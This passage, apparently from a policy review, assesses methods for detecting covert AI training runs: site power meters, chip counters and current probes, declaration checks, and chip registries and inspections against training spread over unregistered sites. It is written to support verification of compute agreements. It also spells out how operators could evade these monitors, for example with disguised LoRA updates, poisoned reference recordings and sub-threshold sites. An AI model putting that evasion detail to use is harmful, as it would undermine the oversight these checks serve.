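and the ratio of the second to the first is 1/√*k*. Twenty sites that each swing by 10 megawatts would together swing by 200 megawatts if they kept time, but by only about 45 if they did not, or 22 per cent as much. Kimpson and colleagues use the same reasoning in a footnote about the power controllers of separate chips.

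The tracker might do worse than this ratio implies because it follows one frequency at a time. If the sites' cadences differ enough to be told apart, the combined record contains *k* weak rhythms, each with only 1/*k* of the original swing.

| Equal sites or islands | Combined swing, out of step | Swing at any one separate cadence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 8 | 35% | 13% |
| 20 | 22% | 5% |
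| 100 | 10% | 1% |

All percentages are relative to the same chips working in step. They measure the size of the signal, not detection rates, which also depend on what else is running.

The √*k* rule assumes the timing of the jobs' power swings is random. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of training jobs by a few seconds so that their swings offset one another, again to help the grid. With such a scheduler, the combined signal could be smaller than the table shows while the jobs kept a steady pace.

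A verifier with a meter at every site avoids most of this loss, since an island that fills a data centre has the same rhythm regardless of other islands. The loss returns when several islands share a meter. For example, an operator can run all eight learners of a Decoupled DiLoCo job in one data centre to protect the run against failures. The building's combined power swing would then be about a third of a single synchronous job's. The tracker might still find one of the eight rhythms. Checking this in simulation would take little work, because the generator already produces several training runs with separate rhythms.

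### Very small islands

On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw by a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4 per cent. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so it lacks the deep pause that makes a large cluster easy to detect. An island of eight chips does pause to exchange gradients, but its links are very fast, so the pauses may be short. Its power swing is probably between 0.4 per cent and the simulation's 30 per cent, a range too wide to be of much use.

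The rest of the building's power draw can also mask that of a small island. Eight chips at 1.2 kilowatts each, the upper limit that Meta's engineers give for their GB200s, draw less than 10 kilowatts. That is under a ten-thousandth of the load of their 150-megawatt data centre, but about 5 per cent of the capacity of one of the panels that feed its racks. Metering at the panels would therefore make small islands much easier to detect, but a site of that size would need several hundred meters.

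### Measurements that would test these inferences

The most useful measurement would be of a real synchronous run on many chips, recorded by an external meter and the chips' own sensors at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but do not yet have the hardware. A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), reports 23.4 hours of recordings of real workloads, but they come from a single H200 chip and cannot show how the power draw of thousands of chips adds up. The study also needs long recordings of real inference at the same facility, including bulk jobs, to replace the invented inference model.

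For distributed training, researchers would run the same model twice on the same hardware at two or more sites, once with an exchange at every step and once with DiLoCo. The meters would need a common clock and at least 3.4 readings a second. The researchers could compare the tracker's score at each site with its score on the combined signal, and measure how quickly the sites fall out of sync after an exchange. Repeating the DiLoCo run with several islands behind one meter would test the √*k* estimate directly.

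To find the smallest detectable island, they could place meters at both the panel and the building entrance, then start with eight chips and add more until the rhythm stood out from the building's other loads. Each measurement should include a period with the operator's usual smoothing switched on, because a large site would probably be running that way when an inspector arrived.

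## Trials that monitor single chips

An eight-chip island would be hard to detect with a meter at a data centre's entrance, but a sensor on each chip avoids this problem. Three 2026 studies tested chip-level monitoring on real hardware. Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into Nvidia's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cable and trained a classifier to recognise AI training. Kimpson used the same kind of probe with software that was trained only on the permitted work and flagged anything else.

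| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters, read once a second | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips in a server | One H200 | One H200 |
| Workloads | 1,396 runs of training, inference and other programs | 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, in five-second recordings | One model of 168 million weights and some non-AI programs, 23.4 hours |
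| Data split | By run, and also by chip model and by disguise | By language model, and also by disguise | By day |
| Main result | 98% accuracy | 97% accuracy | All 188 scored episodes of hidden training detected |
| Weakest case | 43% of runs under one unfamiliar disguise | 48–88% under one unfamiliar disguise, before a second test | No episodes detected with a faulty reference recording |

### Counters read by software

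Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training. It takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and calculates 166 measurements from them, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. Patterns over time matter because the type of arithmetic alone doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work. On an H100, about a third of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

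The researchers then ran five rounds of evader against monitor, with 20 families of disguise. New disguises often worked at first, and a classifier that had seen only honest work missed one of them completely. After training on examples, it caught them all. A verifier can't expect to have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test leaves one out of the training data. In that test, detection stayed above 80 per cent for 18 of the 20 families.

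The classifier did worst, catching 43 per cent of runs, against an evader who had seen its internal workings and used LoRA to train only a small part of the model. When the same evader trained the whole model, it caught 87 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari describe this level of knowledge as a disaster scenario, as if a developer had stolen the classifier from the regulator. But two governments that distrust each other would probably both insist on inspecting the classifier before accepting its results, so an evader with full knowledge may be the normal case. If so, 87 per cent is a better guide than 98 per cent for a large training run. The 43 per cent figure is less relevant there because LoRA is a way of adapting a finished model.

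Accuracy also combines missed training and false alarms in one number. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of permitted 30-second windows, a chip running only permitted work would produce about 29 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine many windows, as with the building meter.

All this assumes that the readings are genuine, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help against forged or replayed ones. Rahman is planning a follow-up for the same reason, and its Manifund funding page, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, lists a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current coil. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another approach for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip, inferring how busy a chip is from how long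 computations and memory accesses take.

Some evidence suggests that outside sensors would add information. On a desktop computer, several of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises kept the CPU busy, and the machine then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's counters recorded. For honest AI and scientific work, the difference was 68 to 80 watts.

### A coil around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the changing magnetic field around a cable. They recorded the coil's signal during inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 open models, which had 4 to 21 billion weights.

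The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip applies the correction to the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. Detecting this dip does not require an especially fast instrument, since reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only from 97 to 95 per cent.

The 97 per cent accuracy is for models that were absent from the classifier's training data, though not always for unfamiliar model families. The collection includes three sizes of Qwen3, for instance, so the classifier could have been tested on one size after training on another. A larger gap is that the inference recordings include only prefill, in which a model processes a prompt, and not decode, in which it generates the answer. Prefill resembles training more than decode does in how it loads a chip,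 so including decode might have made the task easier, but the reported accuracy does not cover it.

Three of the four disguises barely affected a classifier trained on the other disguises. The fourth, which mixed LoRA updates into long stretches of inference, reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. An update took up only about 1 per cent of a recording and hardly changed the averages that the classifier relied on. A second test that searched directly for a dip of the right depth and frequency raised detection to at least 98 per cent. Because Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold to add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, the absence of extra alarms there is not independent evidence that the test avoids them. The fourth disguise also slowed training by 34 to 69 per cent on the four models for which they report the slowdown.

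### Checking a declaration instead

A classifier needs examples of training, and preferably of disguised training too. Kimpson tested a signature check, which needs only recordings of the work that the operator has declared. It works like this:

1. The verifier records the declared work on the operator's chip. Here that was decode, prefill and idling.
2. An isolation forest learns from these recordings. It separates the examples from each other with random cuts, and an unusual one ends up alone after only a few cuts, which gives it a high score.
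3. Further recordings of declared work set the threshold, at a level that 5 per cent of them exceed.
4. The monitor scores the latest five seconds once every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive scores are too high.

Kimpson set the threshold with recordings from one day and tested the monitor on another. On the test day, training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes interrupted the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. A classifier trained on examples from the same chip also detected all 188, but raised three false alarms in about half an hour of honest decode, while the signature check raised none.

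The figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours mostly reflects idle time, since the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and the only alarm occurred then. The test day included less than half an hour of decode, so the data are compatible with as many as six false alarms per hour of decode, and it included no prefill. Even at one alarm every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, unless the verifier required longer or repeated deviations before raising an alarm.

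An alarm also means only that the work differs from the declaration. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously, while the classifier did not flag them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself establish a violation. The check therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. A cloud company with thousands of customers would find it hard to declare everything, and Kimpson did not test how the reference recordings would grow with a longer declaration.

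### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings, those that the software learns from and those that set the threshold. If a declared workload is missing from both, the check is useless for monitoring, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

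An honest mistake can cause a silent failure, which produces no such warning. Kimpson had the software learn only from decode but set the threshold using both decode and idling. Idling scored high because it was not in the data the software had learned from, and this raised the threshold above the scores of real training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

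Training that gets into the reference has a similar effect. Suppose the verifier has 100 recordings for setting the threshold and places it near the fifth-highest score. Declared work scores up to 0.63, training that shares the chip with inference scores 0.66, and training by itself scores 0.68 or more. If six of the 100 recordings contain training by itself, they take the top six places and raise the threshold to about 0.68, so the verifier no longer detects the shared training. In Kimpson's data, adding 18 five-second windows of training to 340 of declared work reduced detection of one such run from 100 per cent to zero.

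A verifier can test a monitor that flags little or nothing by running known training as a positive control and seeing whether the monitor flags it. With the threshold that idling had raised, the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training, so a single control would have exposed the fault. With the 18 added windows, however, the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed the shared run completely. A control using ordinary training would pass and wrongly reassure the verifier. The control has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work might, so the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor.

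Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In an exploratory check, a short reference from one session flagged 29 per cent of honest decode from other days. Witnessing is hard because the operator's software is running on the chip while the inspector watches, so the inspector needs some way to know that the chip is doing only the declared work.

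### From one chip or workload to another

A verifier would like one detector that works on every chip. Rahman and Tajdari got very good results on this for honest workloads. They trained their classifier on eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was above 99 per cent for the B200 and 100 per cent for the other eight. The GPUs ranged from a laptop card to current data-centre chips, but all came from Nvidia. AMD chips, Huawei chips and Google's TPUs, which Google used for Decoupled DiLoCo, are untested.

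Changing the workload caused more problems than changing the chip. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to the new recordings. Both sets were made with the same type of probe on an H200 NVL hosted by Amodo Design. Neither classifier flagged any honest decode, but the one trained without disguised workloads missed an entire run in which training shared the chip with inference. The one trained with disguised workloads caught that run but labelled every window of honest prefill as training.

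Some of this may come from differences in sampling and filtering, and Kimpson's version of the classifier was less accurate than the original even on the original data. Still, a verifier could not have predicted from either classifier which mistake to expect. The signature check avoids this transfer by recording its reference on the monitored chip, which requires a visit to that chip. Kimpson did not test whether a reference from one chip would work on another of the same model.

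### Training spread over several sites

None of these studies included a low-communication run across several sites, or any training that spanned two servers.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect the results to carry over, and they are stronger than those for the building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. A coil on one chip measures the same inner steps wherever the other islands are, and it does not need other chips to run in sync.

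The eight-chip results are also relevant to real decentralised training. Each Covenant-72B peer needed at least eight B200s, and Rahman and Tajdari included servers with eight of these chips. Their classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of unfamiliar disguises designed for several chips, partly because it could recognise the traffic between them. A DiLoCo island of one server would still have traffic between its chips.

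Long training steps are a more serious problem than distance. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contains at least one complete optimiser update, and Kimpson left windows with only part of a step out of the detection rates. Covenant-72B's steps averaged 40 seconds. If a verifier cut such a run into consecutive five-second windows, at most one in eight would contain a whole update. The others would show forward and backward passes, which may well be recognisable, but the published detection rates do not cover them. Kimpson's monitor might still detect such a run, because its windows overlap and a brief update would fall inside four or five in a row, enough to start an alarm. A test on one server with deliberately long steps could settle this.

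A Pluralis contributor's chip is harder to predict because it works only when text arrives. Rahman and Tajdari included the RTX 5090, one of the gaming cards that contributors used, but only with training that ran on that card alone.

The signature check is also harder to apply at sites that are allowed to train. Kimpson declared only inference and idling, so all training was forbidden. A company that spreads a permitted run over several data centres would declare its training, and the recordings that the software learns from would have to include it. Once ordinary training made up 7 per cent of Kimpson's recordings, the monitor stopped flagging a separate run that trained the whole model, though it still flagged LoRA. This suggests that at a site with declared training, the check might accept an undeclared run of the same kind. Nobody has yet shown that it can tell two similar training runs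 apart.

### From a flagged chip to a whole run

Chip-level monitoring needs a sensor on each chip or a trustworthy way to read its counters. Manifund lists a sensor coil at $150, so coils for the 110,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about $16 million. Installing and guarding them would probably cost much more. Gargiulo and Kulp expect to need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. A verifier could instead monitor a random sample of chips. This could catch a large run at a site, which occupies many chips, but could miss a small island.

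A verifier also can't infer much about the size of a run from one flagged chip. At the rate used earlier, an H100 that trained for a hundred days would perform about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the strictest proposed monitoring threshold. It would take about 110 such chips to reach 10²⁴. The verifier therefore has to find out which chips are working together, and can't do so from the counters or the current alone. *TRACE artifact*, the published code of a study of data-centre telemetry, accordingly treats detecting a large run, ruling one out and attributing it as separate tasks. It includes over 20,000 constructed cases, but according to its documentation, the match rates measure only whether the rules are consistent, not how well they detect training.

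Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to link the parts of a training run that a developer has split across several jobs on rented chips. Cloud providers would verify their customers' identities and record each job's total compute, speed and data traffic. For each customer, an algorithm would look for possible training jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange more than a threshold amount of data, *D*. It would add up their compute and flag them for inspection if the total exceeded the legal limit. Seferis and Fist base their case for this method on how training works and did not test it on real jobs.

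They acknowledged that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently. They thought this unlikely for frontier models, because even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a lot of data to exchange at regular intervals. Later runs weaken both reasons. Covenant-72B cut its traffic about 4,400-fold, and Decoupled DiLoCo sends data in a steady stream rather than at intervals. A lower *D* would help with the smaller volume, but it would also connect more unrelated jobs that happen to exchange data.

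Covenant-72B raises two further problems for this method. Its participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare storage, so a provider's records might show them communicating with Cloudflare rather than with each other. The algorithm also examines one customer at a time, so it would not add together the work of 70 separate owners. Cloudflare or the run's organiser could link the participants to the same run if a verifier knew to ask.

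Cankaya goes further and expects that even reliable totals of training compute would not be enough against covert development, because they reveal too little about what the operator trained. That objection depends on what the agreement forbids. If the agreement simply limits FLOP, a total is enough as long as it includes every chip in the run. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training and that all of them report, so chips outside those companies would be missing from the total.

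## An estimate for training spread over unregistered sites

A training run on chips that no provider reports and no inspector has visited would escape every detector described so far. Compute structuring means splitting a run so that each part stays under a reporting limit. The term comes from finance, where it means breaking up a payment into sums too small for the bank to report. Kryś and colleagues describe a developer who divides the work among several cloud companies. A developer who owns the chips could instead spread them across several buildings.

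Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. They think this is too little power to reveal a secret site. They also think a government could easily afford the split even if it made the training run 30 per cent more expensive. They therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, which they expect to be more reliable than looking for data centres.

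Whether such sites have to register depends on the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a US executive order, in force until January 2025, that covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Each of the 20 sites would have been a twentieth of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the lowest training limits, sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, so all 20 sites would have to register. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether a developer could train a large model on sites small enough to fall below even that threshold.

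### Why the line is at 16 chips

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the registration threshold by accident. Sixteen of these chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but according to the draft treaty, those with fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

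The treaty also counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work on the same job, so it already prohibits a large run on many small sites. This rule helps only if somebody discovers that the sites are connected. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring chips, notes that its framework still applies when a run is split over several data centres, provided that each uses high-end chips, but the verifier needs access to those chips.

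### What the model calculates

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the draft treaty. His model assumes ordinary broadband between the sites and a run of up to two years. It starts with the nominal compute, all the operations that the chips perform, and estimates how much of it is useful:

usable compute = nominal compute × η_sync × η_comp × η_copies

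Each η is a number between 0 and 1.

- η_sync covers the loss from exchanging updates rarely. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the synchronisation interval and α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion weights α is about 0.05, so at *H* = 50 the factor is about 0.91.
- η_comp covers the loss from compressing the updates. At 150-fold compression the model sets it at 0.99.
- η_copies covers the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data and moved in different directions. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, and in most of the runs it matters far more than the others.

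Multiplying 0.91, 0.99 and a mid-range 0.5 for the copies gives 0.45. A run that needed 10²⁴ useful FLOP would then have to perform 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of which would count towards a legal limit.

The estimate also accounts for model size. Any amount of compute has a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Small sites have little memory, which pushes a developer towards a smaller model trained on more text than is ideal. The estimate therefore includes how much compute an ordinary cluster would need to reach the same quality with the best balance.

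Rahman concludes that training on unregistered sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

### How far to trust the estimate

The loss factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. Rahman's model extrapolates them to 10 to 300 times the size and up to 250 times the number of copies. Extrapolating in size is safer, because published results suggest that larger models lose less from averaging. Covenant-72B, which Rahman uses as a check, supports this at 72.7 billion weights, but it merged only about 17 copies per round, so it hardly tests the loss from adding copies, which has the largest effect on the result. It also isn't an independent test of compression, because Rahman raised the model's compression setting from 16-fold to 150-fold after seeing what Covenant AI had achieved.

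Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 islands would need six times the FLOP of a centralised run, which is close to the bottom of Rahman's range for the copies factor. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Epoch AI, like Rahman, extrapolated from small experiments.

Rahman says that his extrapolations are usually pessimistic about the developer's chances, but he names three assumptions that favor the developer. The first is that all sites finish each round at the same time, which matters little now that methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can cope with late or missing sites. The second is that the developer has enough good text, which for the largest runs means tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has so far assembled from the open web. The third is that the run may last 740 days.

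That last figure comes from a formula for the longest sensible training run:

*T* = 1 / (*g*_hardware + *g*_software + *g*_investment)

The *g*s are yearly growth rates, taken as natural logarithms. The idea is that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months. For a world under the treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 per cent in hardware efficiency, 50 per cent in software efficiency and 3 per cent in spending:

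*T* = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

The limit depends mostly on how fast training methods improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, as they have recently, the limit would fall to about ten months.

Rahman argues that the conclusion also holds for a much shorter run, because his set-ups would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins after six months. That can be true of the larger set-ups, but one that only just reaches a threshold in two years would get about a quarter of the way there in six months. It could still reach the threshold in that time with at least four times the hardware, but the operation would be easier to notice.

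The paper also claims that such runs could match current frontier models, but its figures do not support this. When useful compute rises tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the quality-adjusted figure rises only about threefold, from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵. Even the larger adjusted figure is less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, which developers often prefer because small models are cheaper to run. But the paper's largest run is overtrained 51-fold, which is more than moderate. He also warns that the scaling law behind the adjustment could be wrong in either direction at this size.

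The finding is therefore most credible at the bottom of the range. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs few copies, and Covenant-72B has already been trained over the internet with nearly half that much compute. Rahman acknowledges that the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Ways to find the sites

A verifier has to find the sites of such a run before any detector can help stop it. Rahman recommends four measures and rates how well each would work.

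| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Few factories make the chips; location checks still to be deployed |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Experience in financial regulation |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Rahman's own simulation |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Experience in nuclear arms control |

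These ratings are judgements that no trial has tested against a hidden training network. Rahman also considers limiting internet bandwidth and monitoring internet traffic, but recommends neither. Unlike the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, which applies inside known data centres, these measures would have to cover everyone's connections.

A chip registry records who owns each chip and tracks it through sale, transfer and destruction. Ansari, who surveyed 20 governance mechanisms from an engineer's point of view, expects a registry to be feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so new chips are fairly easy to count. A registry is particularly useful against distributed runs because distributed training is less efficient, which forces the developer to obtain more chips.

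Chips already in circulation are harder to track. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the rate used earlier, even 100,000 could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, before any losses from distribution. The treaty would track new chips from the factory, but it would not require owners to register every existing chip outside a covered cluster, partly because its drafters expect few such chips to remain. Rahman's registry would have to cover more of these existing chips than the treaty does.

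A registry can also be nearly complete and still miss enough chips for a violation. About 110 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. If a country had a million H100s and registered 99.9 per cent of them, the 1,000 left out would be about nine times as many as that run needs. The treaty's drafters therefore argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total.

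Finding small clusters would also take time. Under the treaty's projected timetable, authorities would locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, although the treaty's text gives governments 120 days to list them all. Its drafters do not expect satellites or power monitoring to help find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The timetable does not include sites below the treaty's threshold.

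Location verification would let a registry check where its chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent, light could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the chip's possible location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. A version that resists serious tampering still needs research.

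H100s have security features that could support location checks, but someone would have to install the software, and the draft treaty notes that owners could decline the update. Rahman says that many chips already in use cannot be converted. Where the system did work, a large number of chips that stopped responding would itself be a warning. The verifier could see where a chip was, but not what it was computing or which other chips it was working with.

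The treaty first defined a cluster by computing speed alone, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay under the limit and still hold a large model. The revised treaty also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. According to Rahman's paper, this change forces a developer to use about five times as many sites for the same quality and raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says that the cost nearly doubles and that the change closes the loophole. Rahman's paper says, more cautiously, that evasion becomes expensive but remains possible. Both sets of numbers come from the simulator, whose results for many copies are uncertain.

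More sites require more people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might talk. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting the operation, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one person reports the run is about 10 per cent with ten people and 99 per cent with 500. Whistleblowing should therefore work much better against huge runs than against one slightly above the strictest limit. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and has recovered billions of dollars through the programme. The US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. But a government can choose its staff carefully and punish those who talk, and a foreign reward programme may never reach its staff.

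Large runs are also easier to trace financially. Investigators who already look for structured payments could look for purchases of chips, buildings and electrical equipment that add up to a training network. Rahman expects this to work well against private organisations in market economies, but does not rate it separately. A state that funds a run directly may leave no commercial trail, though customs data might still show where the chips went. Ansari considers such trade analysis possible today.

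Short-notice "challenge" inspections have the best precedent. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year under their arms treaty. AI sites would be smaller and far more numerous. If 100 hidden sites were scattered among 10,000 possible buildings, 18 random inspections would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors therefore need leads from a registry, an informant or a bank. Once they find one site, its equipment and records may lead them to others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since an asynchronous run can continue after losing a few sites.

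### Testing the claim that a combination is enough

Rahman concludes that these measures restore the ability to monitor distributed training and let governance continue "without loopholes". MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. The measures reinforce one another because a memory limit increases the number of sites, which increases the number of chips, invoices and employees that could expose the run.

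The conclusion is plausible for private groups, especially for large runs. Such a group has to buy its chips from a supplier, pay its staff and stay out of trouble with its own government. Two of the four measures have a high rating against such groups.

The case for detection is much weaker against states, because Rahman rates no measure above medium there. Combining mediocre measures helps a great deal if they fail for separate reasons. Four independent measures, each with a 50 per cent chance of exposing a run, would together have a 94 per cent chance. But a government that runs the project could also control the registry entries, the employees and the money. If one cause made all four measures fail together, the combined chance would stay at 50 per cent. Rahman's model calculates the cost of training, not the chance of detection, so it cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

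Timing weakens the conclusion further, because whistleblower programmes and inspections could start with today's chips but secure location checks could not. Ansari also finds that, across the field, the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips to measure their total compute would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

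Rahman has published the simulator's code, so other researchers can change its assumptions. Outside scrutiny would be useful because Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty, gave extensive feedback on the paper. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that the combination would make large hidden runs costly and risky. Whether it would give one government enough confidence in another is still unknown.

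### A perfect detector and a missing site

For a run on unregistered sites, the verifier's chances are

chance of catching the run = chance of finding its sites × chance of recognising the training there

Suppose the chance of finding enough of the sites is 20 per cent. Improving the detector from 97 per cent accuracy to perfection would raise the overall chance from 19.4 to 20 per cent. Doubling the chance of finding the sites would roughly double it. (If the verifier finds only some of them, there is also the problem of adding up their compute.)

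High coverage of the country's chips does not make the detector reliable, because the operator decides where to train. If 99 per cent of the chips are perfectly monitored, the operator of a forbidden run will use the remaining 1 per cent, provided that is enough, rather than spread the run evenly over all the chips.

Good detectors at registered sites are still worth having, because without them an operator could train openly in a declared data centre. To evade them, the operator has to obtain separate chips, accept the losses in Rahman's model and risk discovery at every site. A pilot can provide evidence about how well detectors work at registered sites. But the bandwidth trial, the simulated power meter and the chip-level studies all began with hardware whose location the researchers knew, so their detection rates don't show how many other chips exist or where they are.

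## What a trial must test before it supports a claim about frontier training

In every detection test so far, the researchers either chose the hardware themselves or simulated it. The results of these tests apply to a real agreement only as far as the training being inspected resembles the training in the test. The table below compares the tests on the points that matter most for training runs spread over several sites.

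| Test | Measurement | Scale | Multi-site or low-communication training | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between servers | Four real chips | DiLoCo at one setting, without compression | Compression, reinforcement learning, a hostile operator |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole site | One simulated data centre | None | Any real facility, several islands behind one meter |
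| Chaudhary and colleagues | Power use of several sites together | Three simulated data centres | Three sites in step, no low-communication run | Sites that drift out of step |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on each chip | Real servers with up to eight chips | None | Forged readings, runs across several servers |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One real chip | None | Generating answers, long training steps |
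| Kimpson | Current to one chip | One real chip, one small model | None | Operators who adapt to the monitor, sites with declared training |
| Seferis and Fist | Cloud providers' records | No experiment | Argument only | Any trial on real jobs |
| Rahman | Cost of a run on hidden sites | Computer model | Thousands of copies, by extrapolation | Chance of detection |

Only Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested low-communication training against a working monitor, and their two servers were connected by one fast link. Google and Covenant AI have trained across real distances, but neither has published readings from a verifier's instruments. So there is almost no evidence on whether a monitor can detect low-communication training across real distances.

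### Four claims that need different evidence

Ansari grades verification mechanisms on a scale from ideas with no clear route to a working device up to systems already in use. He rates software that recognises training as deployable today if the operator cooperates, but as needing more engineering if the operator tries to defeat it. Such software has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions, though Ansari notes that accuracy falls when a developer divides training among several providers.

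Experts disagree more widely about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Part of this disagreement may come from asking whether a method is ready without specifying what for. A verifier might want to make any of four claims:

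- **Chip claim:** this chip is training a model.
- **Site claim:** this site is training a model.
- **Run claim:** these sites form one run above the threshold.
- **Country claim:** no such run exists in this country.

To support the chip claim, a trial needs recordings from the kinds of chip the verifier will meet, doing both permitted and forbidden work. A test in one room can provide them, because a sensor on a chip responds only to that chip. The forbidden work should include whatever a distributed run does differently inside the chip, such as long steps and waits for data. Even with a perfect detector, an alarm would not prove that a model had improved. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a control run that carried out training but discarded each update.

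To test the site claim, researchers have to record many chips behind a shared meter, along with the other loads of a real data centre. One co-located cluster is enough if the site would hold a single large island. If several islands might share the building, the test must include low-communication training. The test islands can be in one place, with software slowing the links between them, because the distance between islands doesn't change the load that a power meter records.

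According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, tamper detection can show that an instrument's readings are genuine, but not the details of what the chips computed. This limit applies to power meters and bandwidth monitors generally. A claim about a site that depends on the kind of model or the training data therefore needs other evidence, such as a rerun of declared work.

No test at a single site can support the run claim, because the verifier has to show that the sites exchanged training data and that their combined compute exceeded the limit. The network taps proposed by Cankaya and colleagues might help show the exchange, since they hash whatever enters and leaves a data centre. If taps at opposite ends of a connection recorded the same hashes, the verifier would know that the same data had passed both points. The hashes might not match if equipment between the taps repackaged or re-encrypted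 the data. Cankaya and colleagues designed the taps for the inference traffic of one data centre, so a trial would have to establish whether they can link sites.

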